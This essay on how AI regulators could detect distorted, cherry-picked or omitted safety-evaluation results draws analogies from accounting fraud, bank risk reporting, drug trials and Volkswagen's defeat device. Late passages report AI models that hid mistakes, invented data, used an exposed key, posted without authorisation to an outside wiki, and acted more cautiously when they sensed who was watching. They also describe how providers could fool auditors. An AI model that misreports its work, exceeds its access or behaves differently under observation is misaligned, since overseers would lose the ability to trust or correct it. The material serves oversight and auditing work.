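Beneish's model, the M-score, identified about half of the manipulators before the public learned of them. With a lower cut-off, it caught 76% of the manipulators in the data he used to build it, but also flagged 17.5% of the other companies. False alarms can be much more common elsewhere. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied a cut-off of −2.2 to 25,468 Greek companies and flagged 33% of them, too many for most inspectorates to visit. Beneish later co-wrote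 a comparison of seven models, which found that newer ones caught nearly twice as many frauds but raised far more false alarms. According to the Kelley School of Business, where he teaches, the comparison concluded that the M-score remained the most economical for investors.

An AI regulator could build a similar score. It might combine signs of distortion, such as a high rate of dropped items or a hazard score that is low for a model so good at ordinary programming, with motives, such as a nearby threshold or an imminent release. The weights would be hard to choose, because Beneish could fit his to dozens of known manipulators, while an AI regulator has no comparable list of confirmed cases and would have to rely on judgement. Even if the score matched Beneish's rates, flagging 76% of distorted submissions and 17.5% of honest ones, a regulator with 30 submissions, two of them distorted,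 would expect to flag one or two of the distorted ones and about five honest ones. That is acceptable for little more than deciding whom to inspect first.

### Banks that understated their own risk

Regulators can also check accounts against later results. Large banks use their own models to calculate value-at-risk, an estimate of how much they could lose by trading. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use these figures to decide how much capital the bank must hold, so a low figure saves it money, much as a low hazard score can spare a developer extra safeguards.

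*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared such figures with later losses at 16 commercial banks between 2002 and 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. A breach is a day on which the loss exceeds the reported figure. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter, or 1% of roughly 63 trading days. The average was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it ranged from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

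A crisis can surprise honest forecasters, so Begley and colleagues looked at which banks made the errors and when. They controlled for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. Extra risk-taking by banks short of capital would not explain this, because an accurate model would produce a higher risk figure and the breach rate would stay at one day in 100. These banks also had the most to gain from reporting a low risk figure.

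Begley and colleagues used another threshold to test whether the weaker banks simply had worse models in those quarters. Banks with five or more breaches in a year face closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Those just above the line already face many of these consequences, so they have less to lose from further breaches. They had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five breaches may have a somewhat worse model than one with four, but that alone would hardly explain so large a difference. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger data set.

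The evidence is much weaker for any single bank. Over 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of seeing losses exceed its reported figure five or more times. If losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should, that chance is still only about 56%. Begley and colleagues could detect the pattern because they had data from more than 30,000 trading days.

### Later evidence about an AI model

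For an AI model, the later evidence would include incidents, reports of misuse, and harmful requests the model answered after release. The EU already requires reports of serious incidents. But this evidence can contradict only a submission that included a forecast. A 6% failure rate on 500 test prompts doesn't predict how often real users will get harmful answers, because real requests differ from the test.

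A regulator could ask a developer for a forecast that it can check. Suppose the developer predicts that its model will give harmful answers to 1% of the real requests that its filters mark as dangerous. If reviewers later examine 1,000 of these requests at random, they should find about ten harmful answers. Sixteen or more would be grounds for questions. Reviewers would find that many less than 5% of the time if the forecast were accurate, but about 84% of the time if the true rate were 2%.

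Raw counts of incidents are harder to use. A popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one, and a developer that searches its logs carefully will report more than one that doesn't look. Safeguards may also change after the test. A developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn how people misuse the model.

The developer controls the later evidence, so it could distort the check on its forecast. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most of the banks they studied checked their value-at-risk models against profits that included fees and commissions, which those models do not cover. The extra income could hide trading losses and let a faulty model pass. An AI developer could similarly mix harmless requests into the sample it uses to check its forecast.

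The worst outcomes provide almost no evidence of this kind. Suppose developers estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance may be 1 in 100. With ten such models in use, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99% if the developers are right and 90% if the chance is 1 in 100. Such a year would do little to show which figure is correct, and waiting for catastrophes to find out would be unacceptable.

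Independent retests could provide an answer sooner. A regulator could record how far each submitted score differed from the retest score, then check whether the errors favored the developer more when it had more to gain. Begley and colleagues made the same comparison using capital shortages as the incentive. Here, the incentive could be, for example, a score close to a threshold.

### Too few submissions

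A regulator might receive, say, 30 comparable frontier submissions a year, whereas Chardonnens and Wallmeier had 65,052 annual results from American companies and 50,625 from European ones.

Suppose a regulator has 30 submissions, and a fifth of honest scores would fall close to the threshold, half on each side. Developers then push a third of the scores just above the line to just below it, a rate similar to Burgstahler and Dichev's estimate for small losses. Of the six scores near the threshold, about four would then be below it instead of three. Honest reporting would put at least five of the six below the line 11% of the time, so a regulator that accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm could act only if all six were below. With this much manipulation, that would happen 9% of the time.

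| Submissions | Scores near the threshold | Chance of detecting the bunching |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 9% |
| 300 | 60 | 83% |

At 30 submissions a year, collecting 300 would take ten years, and the tests and thresholds would have changed by then. *An alternative approach to detect earnings management* proposes a method that found the profit-and-loss gap in smaller samples, but no method can extract much information from six scores.

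Counting several tests from each submission improves detection less than adding the same number of independent scores would, because a model that is good at one dangerous task is often good at others. If each of the 30 submissions reports ten hazard scores, and scores from the same submission have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 scores are equivalent to about 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55, independent ones. About 11 of those would be near the threshold, which raises the chance of detection to roughly 23%.

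Regulators would collect more data where many providers face the same rule. A regulator in China, for example, could look for refusal rates that bunch just above the national standard's 95% pass mark. Regulators in different places could pool their submissions if they agreed on common tests. A regulator could also ask a single company for the hazard scores of every snapshot it tested during development. There might be hundreds of these, although snapshots of the same model are closely related.

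One submission can contain thousands of durations and token counts, so there are already enough item-level records for digit checks. Real use of the models would supply far more records, enough to check forecasts of harmful answers every month if the regulator or an independent reviewer draws the sample.

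## Finding the results that were left out

Comparisons across submissions can use only the results that developers submit. If a developer ran a test and never reported it, the submission may contain no trace of it. The surest way to notice a missing result is to check the submission against a list of planned tests that the developer could not edit after seeing the scores.

### The missing antidepressant trials

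Medicine has the best-documented example. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, but it doesn't have to publish them all in journals. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and looked for a journal article matching each one.

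| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals appeared positive (48 of 51). About half of that difference comes from the 23 trials missing from the journals, since leaving them out raises the share the FDA considered positive to 73% (37 of 51). The rest comes from the 11 trials whose articles conveyed a better outcome than the FDA had found. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the journals than in the FDA's data, with a difference of up to 69% for individual drugs.

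The study could not determine whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, the published record was just as misleading to a doctor choosing a drug.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and explained that the FDA's list works because the agency receives each trial's plan before the trial begins. A company therefore cannot later hide that the trial took place or change its main measure unnoticed. Journals had accurately reported 7 (47%) of the 15 newer trials that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Turner and colleagues think new rules, including compulsory public registration of trials, probably caused much of the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and publicity might have achieved it anyway.

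Two of the newer trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, show how combining trials can hide bad results. Neither trial was positive by the FDA's standard. They were published only in a single article that combined them and used a different method for patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the original method, the p-value was 0.27. An AI developer could similarly combine two worrying hazard tests into one score and change the scoring rule. A regulator that saw only the combined score would have no reason to ask about either test.

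### Outcomes that changed after registration

A trial can also appear in print with some of its planned results missing. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for such omissions in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. Before a trial starts, researchers specify its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths or pain after six months. The COMPare team looked up those outcomes in each trial's protocol, or in its entry in an official register if no protocol was public, and then searched the article for each one.

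The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. If an article disclosed a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons for a change.

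COMPare did not show that researchers had switched outcomes to get better results, but an earlier review cited by Goldacre and colleagues gives some evidence on this. In the eight studies it found on the effect of switching, the switches favoured significant results in half the trials.

The method is slow but feasible. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, and Mo and colleagues note that researchers still make such comparisons by hand, though software could probably do much of the work. Getting corrections was harder. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every letter. An AI regulator would be in a stronger position because it can demand an explanation from the developer.

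Both studies depended on a record of planned tests that was made before the results existed and that the people reporting the results could not change unnoticed. AI regulators do not yet have such a record, although registering evaluations in advance would create one. Under the EU Code, the developer decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office has no independent list to check them against.

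### Estimating what is missing without a list

Medical researchers often have to look for missing studies without a list of the studies that were run. They usually use a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision. Large studies cluster near the true effect at the top and small ones scatter widely at the bottom, so a complete set of studies looks like an upside-down funnel. If researchers have held back small studies with disappointing results, one of the lower corners of the funnel will be empty.

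Suppose a safety change raises a model's refusal rate by 2 percentage points, and the standard error of the measured gain is 0.4 points in large tests and 4 points in small ones. If the developer reports only statistically significant gains, nearly all the large tests will appear, with an average gain of about 2 points. But a small test will appear only if it happened to show a gain of about 8 points or more, so the chart will be lopsided at the bottom, where the small tests are plotted.

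This works only if people hide small studies more readily than large ones and if small studies have no other reason to give different results. It also needs enough studies to form a shape. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied funnel plots to the published trials of the 12 older antidepressants and found no asymmetry for any of the drugs. Yet 23 of the 74 trials on the FDA's list were missing, including 60% of those for sertraline and 67% of those for bupropion. The drugs averaged only about four published trials each, too few to form much of a funnel.

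A lopsided plot is also weak evidence that results were left out. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* points out that a gap in the plot can't prove that the missing studies ever existed. The evidence is even weaker for AI tests. A hazard test may be small because experts had to write every question, which may also make it harder than a large test. A developer can also leave out a test of 5,000 items as easily as one of 50.

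The test for excess significance avoids the assumption about size. It asks whether a group of studies contains more significant results than the studies had the power to produce. The researcher assumes a plausible true effect, calculates each study's power to detect it and adds the powers together:

expected number of significant results = power₁ + power₂ + … + powerₙ

Suppose a developer reports ten tests of a new safety filter, nine of which show a significant improvement. If each test had 50% power, the regulator should expect five significant results, and nine or more would occur only about 1% of the time. But if the filter works better than the regulator assumed and each test had 80% power, nine or more would occur about 38% of the time. Whether the results look suspicious therefore depends on how well the regulator assumes the filter works.

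*Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* (Tsilidis, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2013) examined 4,445 comparisons from animal experiments, of which 1,719 were significant. The researchers expected 919 significant results when they took the most precise experiment on each treatment as the best guide to its true effect, and 1,450 when they used the average of all experiments on that treatment. The average is the more cautious choice because missing studies will already have inflated it, which raises the expected count. The excess under both assumptions is good evidence of bias somewhere in the field. But for Parkinson's disease, the 228 significant results were more than the 202 expected under one assumption and fewer than the 254 expected under the other.

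The test is much weaker when applied to a single treatment, for which Tsilidis and colleagues typically had eight comparisons. It also cannot identify why there are too many significant results, since unpublished studies, selective analysis and fabrication all have this effect. Sometimes researchers cannot use the test at all. *Reporting of Positive Results in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a study of mindfulness therapies, planned to apply it but ran into "three substantive barriers".

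An AI regulator could try the test on claims that a safety measure works, because developers usually support these by comparing results before and after adding the measure. The test is of little use for hazard scores, because a developer who reports that a model solved 12% of tasks makes no claim about statistical significance.

### What model reports omit

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of these reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a report should say about each test of chemical or biological risk. The three reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available in spring 2025.

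At least one report gave some or all of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria. No report met any of the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reports often met fewer criteria for individual tests than the combined figure suggests. The Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23.

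Missing context can hide a worrying result even when the report includes the score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had answered a harder version of the questions on one of the six tests.

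The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. In a virology test where the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no increase in risk. When the test's creators, SecureBio, instead required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only later, so there is no sign that OpenAI avoided it. But a developer that now ran both formats and reported only the single-answer results would be hiding the improvement.

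STREAM measures how well a developer describes the tests it chose to report. A developer could meet every criterion for four tests and leave out a fifth. Some criteria can still help reveal missing results because they call for the number of runs and for results under alternative conditions. If a developer states that it ran a test six times but shows one score, the regulator knows there are five more scores to request.

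In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured missing information on a much larger scale. They collected about 102,000 published results and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. In those cases, the developers supplied none of these settings, while the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6%.

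The gap is in the reported settings rather than the scores, so it is not evidence that developers hide bad results. Part of it may also come from how the results reached the database, since some came from standard testing software, which can record settings automatically. More troubling for a regulator, 98.2% of model–benchmark combinations had results from only one party. Outside results could help reveal what a developer left out, but they rarely cover the same combinations.

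### Epoch AI's test for selective reporting

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mostly the work of Epoch AI, compared reported and unreported benchmarks and found no significant sign of strategic reporting. The researchers took nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score, and ten on which none had. They estimated each model's ability separately from the two groups, on a common scale where the best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year.

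Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. A permutation test gave p-values from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark the researchers used to set the scale.

This is mildly reassuring about the industry as a whole, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate amount of selective reporting. A significant gap would also have been ambiguous, because training a model to do well on popular benchmarks produces the same pattern. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, funded the research, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

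The result is also weak evidence about safety submissions, because developers want high scores on most of these benchmarks. A regulator could adapt the method to hazard tests by looking for the opposite bias. If a developer were leaving out its worst results, its models would look less capable on the hazard tests it reported than on similar tests run by outsiders. The comparison would need many outside results, which are scarce for the most dangerous capabilities.

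### Tests that vanish between reports

A developer's own earlier reports can partly replace an official list. If it reported a test for its last two models, the regulator can reasonably expect the test to appear again. The regulator can make a table with one row for every test the developer has ever reported and one column for each model, then look for gaps and changes. A small one might look like this:

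| Hazard test | January model | June model | December model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network break-ins (threshold 20%) | 12% | 18% | Not reported |
| Chemistry questions | 88% | 97% | Not reported |
| Virology questions | 52%, one answer required | 60%, one answer required | 46%, all answers required |
| Persuasion | 8% | 9% | 9% |

The missing break-in score is the most urgent. The model was improving quickly and had almost reached the threshold, so the next score could well have crossed it. The regulator should ask whether the developer ran the test on the December model and, if so, request the result.

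The developer probably dropped the chemistry test for an honest reason. Developers retire tests that have become too easy because those tests no longer distinguish between models. But when a hazard test is too easy, the model can do almost every task in it. A developer that retires a hazard test should therefore report a final score or say plainly that the model has reached the top of the scale.

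The virology score appears to have fallen from 60% to 46%, but the December test was harder. The developer could run both formats on the same model to see how much the harder test lowered the score. The regulator should require this whenever a developer replaces or changes a test, since otherwise results from the new version can't be compared with earlier ones.

One gap is weak evidence, but a regulator can pool the gaps from several developers and check whether they depend on the expected result. Suppose developers reported 40 hazard tests last year and dropped 12 of them this year. Ten of the 40 scored within five points of a threshold last year, and developers dropped eight of those ten. If dropping a test had nothing to do with the threshold, we would expect about three of the ten to be dropped, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 4,400. The regulator would still have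 to read the developers' explanations, because many of the gaps could come from several companies retiring the same flawed benchmark at once.

The table can't reveal a test that never appeared in any report. It may also discourage developers from reporting new tests, since they will be expected to report each one again. Regulators can reduce that problem by accepting a short, specific reason for dropping a test, as COMPare did with declared changes.

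### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have a bolder solution, which is to assume the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed the argument in 1981, when they considered sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Applied to a hazard test, it has five premises:

1. The developer has a result, and the regulator knows that it does.
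2. The developer can stay silent, but it cannot report a false score.
3. Reporting the score costs nothing.
4. The developer always wants the regulator to believe that the score is low.
5. The regulator knows all this and draws the right conclusion from silence, and the developer knows that it will.

Suppose lower scores are better and scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would assume an average score of 50, so every developer with a score below 50 would gain by reporting it. Once they had reported, the regulator would assume that the remaining developers averaged 75. Those below 75 would then gain by reporting, which would raise the assumed average for the rest to 87.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has nothing to gain by reporting. The regulator therefore learns every score without forcing anyone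 to report.

These premises seldom hold fully. An altered score violates the assumption that developers cannot lie. Publishing a hazard result can do harm if the details would help an attacker, although a confidential report to a regulator avoids most of this risk. A developer may also want a high score, for example because it sells its model to companies that test their own computer systems for weaknesses, so its silence would not clearly mean that the score was high.

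### When nobody knows that a result exists

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the regulator knows a result exists. A developer that never ran the test also reports nothing, so one with a bad result can withhold it and look the same. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed this situation in 1985, and the hacking example shows how much difference the regulator's uncertainty makes.

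Suppose a share q of developers ran the test, and the regulator can't tell which. Developers that did run it will report scores below some cut-off t and hide the rest. At the cut-off, a developer does equally well by reporting or staying silent, so t must equal the average score the regulator assumes for silent developers. That group mixes untested models, which average 50, with hidden scores between t and 100. Solving for t gives

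t = 100 × (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Share of developers that ran the test | Score the regulator should infer from silence | Share of results that developers hide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 41% |
| 90% | 76 | 24% |
| 99% | 91 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | None |

Even when 99% of developers have run the test, about one result in eleven stays hidden. When only half have run it, the regulator's best guess at a silent developer's score is 59, but the hidden scores average 79. Assuming the worst about every silent developer would be no better, because about 70% of them would have no result to hide.

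The regulator can restore much of the argument's force by asking each developer whether it ran a particular test. If the law penalises false answers, a developer with a bad score must then reveal that it has one, lie or refuse to answer, and the regulator can infer much more from a refusal than from the silence of a developer it never asked. But the regulator has to name the test. It can also ask for a list of every hazard test the developer ran, though it would need access to internal records to check that the list was complete.

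Outsiders may not know that anything has been left out, as an episode in September 2026 shows. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an incident in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. They reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Before that, nobody outside OpenAI could have read its silence as bad news, because they did not know there was an incident to disclose. This was an incident and not a test result, but an unreported test would usually be harder to find because it leaves no posts on a public website.

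### Bad results that developers publish

Developers sometimes publish unflattering findings when no law requires it. Less than two weeks after the wiki report, OpenAI released six accounts of misbehaviour by its unreleased models and set out how it would report such cases in future. *OpenAI discloses six cases of its models hiding mistakes* (Constantin, 2026) describes them. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures used a password-like key that someone had accidentally exposed online, failed to find the figures and made them up. In another, a model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

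OpenAI had also published bad news before the wiki report. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) states that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

These disclosures are evidence against the simplest version of the argument from silence, in which a developer reports only what makes it look safe. The model reports are also evidence against it, since Google published hazard scores that matched or exceeded those of human experts, even though it left out the comparison with experts. Companies may disclose bad results because their staff think it right, because they want a reputation for candour or because they expect the facts to emerge anyway. Outside pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's September accounts, given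 their timing, but it cannot explain the July one.

A regulator still cannot infer from six published cases that there were no others. These disclosures also do not show how developers treat a hazard score that would trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release, when they would be more tempted to stay silent. The disclosures are most useful for deciding what else to request. A company that has described failures found during internal use has shown that it keeps records of them, so a regulator can ask for the records behind the published cases and for any cases the company decided not to publish.

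If reporting a failure leads to months of questions while omitting it has no consequences, developers will learn to disclose less. The regulator should therefore treat an unexplained gap in the results at least as severely as the bad result it might conceal, and give developers credit for reporting a problem before anyone else finds it.

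## Re-running the evaluation independently

A regulator with access to the model can run its own tests in three ways, each of which exposes a different problem. It can repeat the developer's test on the same items, run new items of the same kind, or use the same kind of items but put more effort into elicitation.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks. The table gives three reasons why that figure might be misleadingly low and what a regulator might find in each case.

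| Test | Altered scores | Selected tasks | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Same tasks, same settings | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| New tasks, same settings | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| New tasks, stronger elicitation | 22% | 22% | 40% |

If the regulator changes one thing at a time when it re-runs the evaluation, the step where the score jumps indicates the likely cause. Going straight to new tasks and better tools saves time, but if the regulator's score then differs from the developer's, it can't tell whether the developer altered scores or selected tasks.

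Repeating the same tasks is a poor way to catch a developer that reported the luckiest of several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times, and a repeat would typically score 2.5 points higher than the lowest of those runs, which is within ordinary noise. New tasks serve the same purpose as the inspector's fresh data and have the same weakness, since they may be harder than the original tasks.

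Re-running an evaluation with stronger elicitation is a better test of how dangerous the model is than of whether the developer reported honestly, since the developer's lower score may have been accurate for the settings it described. If evaluators fail to raise the score, that is only weak evidence of safety, because someone more skilled might succeed.

### How many items to re-run

Suppose a model complied with 50 of 500 harmful requests, and the developer changed 25 of those 50 records, 5% of the total, to show refusals. The developer would then report a failure rate of 5% instead of 10%.

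If the developer changed only the scores and left the harmful replies in place, the regulator can rescore a random sample of outputs without running the model. One harmful reply marked as a refusal proves an error. If 5% of the scores were changed, a sample of 59 records from a large set has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, as with the samples that developers attach under the EU Code. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the set. Even a set of 500 requires 56 records, slightly fewer because the regulator never draws the same record twice. Accountants call this method discovery sampling.

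If the developer replaced the replies as well, the regulator has to run the model again, and even honest records will produce some mismatches. The earlier model always refuses 430 of the prompts, never refuses 30 and refuses the other 40 half the time, so two honest runs should disagree on about 20 prompts, with about 10 in each direction. After the developer's changes, about 30 prompts recorded as refusals would get harmful answers, and only about 5 would change the other way. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in that direction about once in 90,000 tries.

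A smaller re-run gives the regulator fewer disagreements to compare. The table assumes that the developer picked the 25 failures at random and that the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Prompts checked | Detection by rescoring, if the replies are intact | Detection by re-running, if the developer replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 95% | 15% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 44% |
| 200 | Over 99% | 86% |
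| 500 | 100% | Over 99% |

Running each sampled prompt several times helps detect doctored or cherry-picked results. If the developer recorded a refusal but the model complies in all ten repeats, the developer's run is the only one of the eleven that differs. If the records are honest, then among prompts where exactly one run differs, that run should be the developer's only one time in eleven.

The changes might all be in one category, such as the 60 prompts about poisons. A random sample of the whole set would still need 56 records for a 95% chance of including one of the 25. A regulator that already suspects the poison prompts needs to rescore only six of them for the same chance, because 25 of the 60 are false. But a regulator that checks only four of the eight categories to save effort has an even chance of missing the problem.

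Tampering is harder to catch when a developer changes 5% of the scores within one category, such as three of the 60 poison prompts. A sample of 56 from the whole set would include at least one of the three only 30% of the time. To be 95% sure of including one, the regulator would have to check 38 of the 60 poison prompts. The same assurance for eight categories of similar size would take about 300 of the 500 prompts. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand whether it wants to vouch for the overall score or for each category, and check the most dangerous categories in full.

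### Checking that it is the same model

A re-run is of little use if the developer supplies a different model from the one it tested, or sells a different one to the public. A shared name doesn't prove that two models are the same, so researchers compare what the models write.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question as a two-sample test. The auditor takes 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token or character. The auditor then uses these counts to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers and a p-value, as in the earlier comparison of embeddings.

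In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It nearly always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. It also detected brief further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, which matters to a regulator because a little extra training can change what a model refuses.

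Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced output that differed from what the weights Meta had published would produce, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of these differed from Meta's model more than an entirely different model would have. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its services passed. The researchers say they shared nothing with the providers before publication.

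A service may be flagged for innocent reasons, since providers compress models to save money and their software has bugs. Differences in output also predicted differences in accuracy on programming tasks only moderately well, so a flagged model might still earn the same safety score. A more worrying error is that a test using Wikipedia topics could miss a model that behaves differently when asked about explosives. A regulator should therefore use prompts like those in the evaluation.

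Later work found that the test by Gao and colleagues misses small or partial changes and rejects honest providers who change permitted settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that different serving software can make the same model look like two different models. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited honest services running one model in nine permitted configurations, and the test rejected every service that had switched the model's reasoning off. Collecting more data makes these false rejections more likely, because the settings do change the output.

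Lu and colleagues propose listing every permitted configuration and accepting the provider's claim if one of them alone explains all the evidence. With their own measurements, this cut false accusations for that model from 68.6% to 1.4%. A regulator is well placed to use this method because it can require the developer to submit the list.

Substitution that affects only some requests is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies a provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. When the researchers adjusted two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate honest changes of settings, neither had any power with 200 requests. The new method measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. It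 had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 comparisons, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 honest services. But it detected nothing at the 10% rate in one comparison, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable models.

Complete substitution is much easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) clearly separated honest services from complete substitutions among 16 models, using 250 requests per audit.

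A regulator checking safety evidence may need two comparisons, because a helpful-only version of a model should produce different output from the public product. The regulator can compare the model it receives with the developer's own test records, and separately compare the public service with the version the developer says it released.

### What Volkswagen's official test missed

If a product has been rigged to pass an official test, repeating that test can produce the same misleading result. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen diesel cars and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens had met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

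In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had software that could detect the official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers. The cars would have passed however many times regulators repeated the laboratory test.

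The road results alone were not proof, because hills and traffic raise emissions and the legal limit applied to the laboratory test. But the BMW mostly stayed within the limit on similar roads, so the roads could not explain the Volkswagens' results. Comparison models can similarly show whether a set of prompts is unusually hard. Volkswagen still blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year after the engineers' report came out in May 2014. It confessed only when regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models.

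*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found. An AI company could similarly mislead a regulator by routing requests from the regulator's account to a more cautious model.

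The simplest defence is to send the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. Godinot and colleagues also suggest planting requests whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider changes a share s of its answers and fails to recognise a planted request with probability q, then k planted requests expose it with probability

1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ

If the provider changes 5% of its answers and the auditor plants 59 requests, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the provider when the provider recognises none of them, and a 78% chance when it recognises half. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for programs that give yes-or-no decisions, in which the provider must answer a much larger set of questions without learning which ones count. To be confident of passing, the provider has to falsify far more answers, which makes it easier to catch.

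A difference between the two accounts may come from the model rather than the developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have noticed who is asking. If the regulator finds a difference, it should ask for the developer's routing rules before alleging a Volkswagen-style scheme.

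### When honest results fail to reproduce

Results often fail to reproduce even when nobody has a motive to cheat. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

Randomness explains some of these gaps, and missing information about settings probably explains many more. In the same collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. If a developer allowed 50,000 tokens per task and the regulator allows only 10,000, the model may run out of tokens and fail tasks it solved in the developer's test.

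Mistakes in an unfamiliar set-up usually make a model perform worse, so a regulator that gets a lower hazard score than the developer should suspect its own set-up first. A higher score is harder to attribute to such mistakes, because a broken tool seldom helps a model break into a computer.

Models also change after the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from several companies make investment decisions about start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The notice that providers promised for such changes ranged from none to six months.

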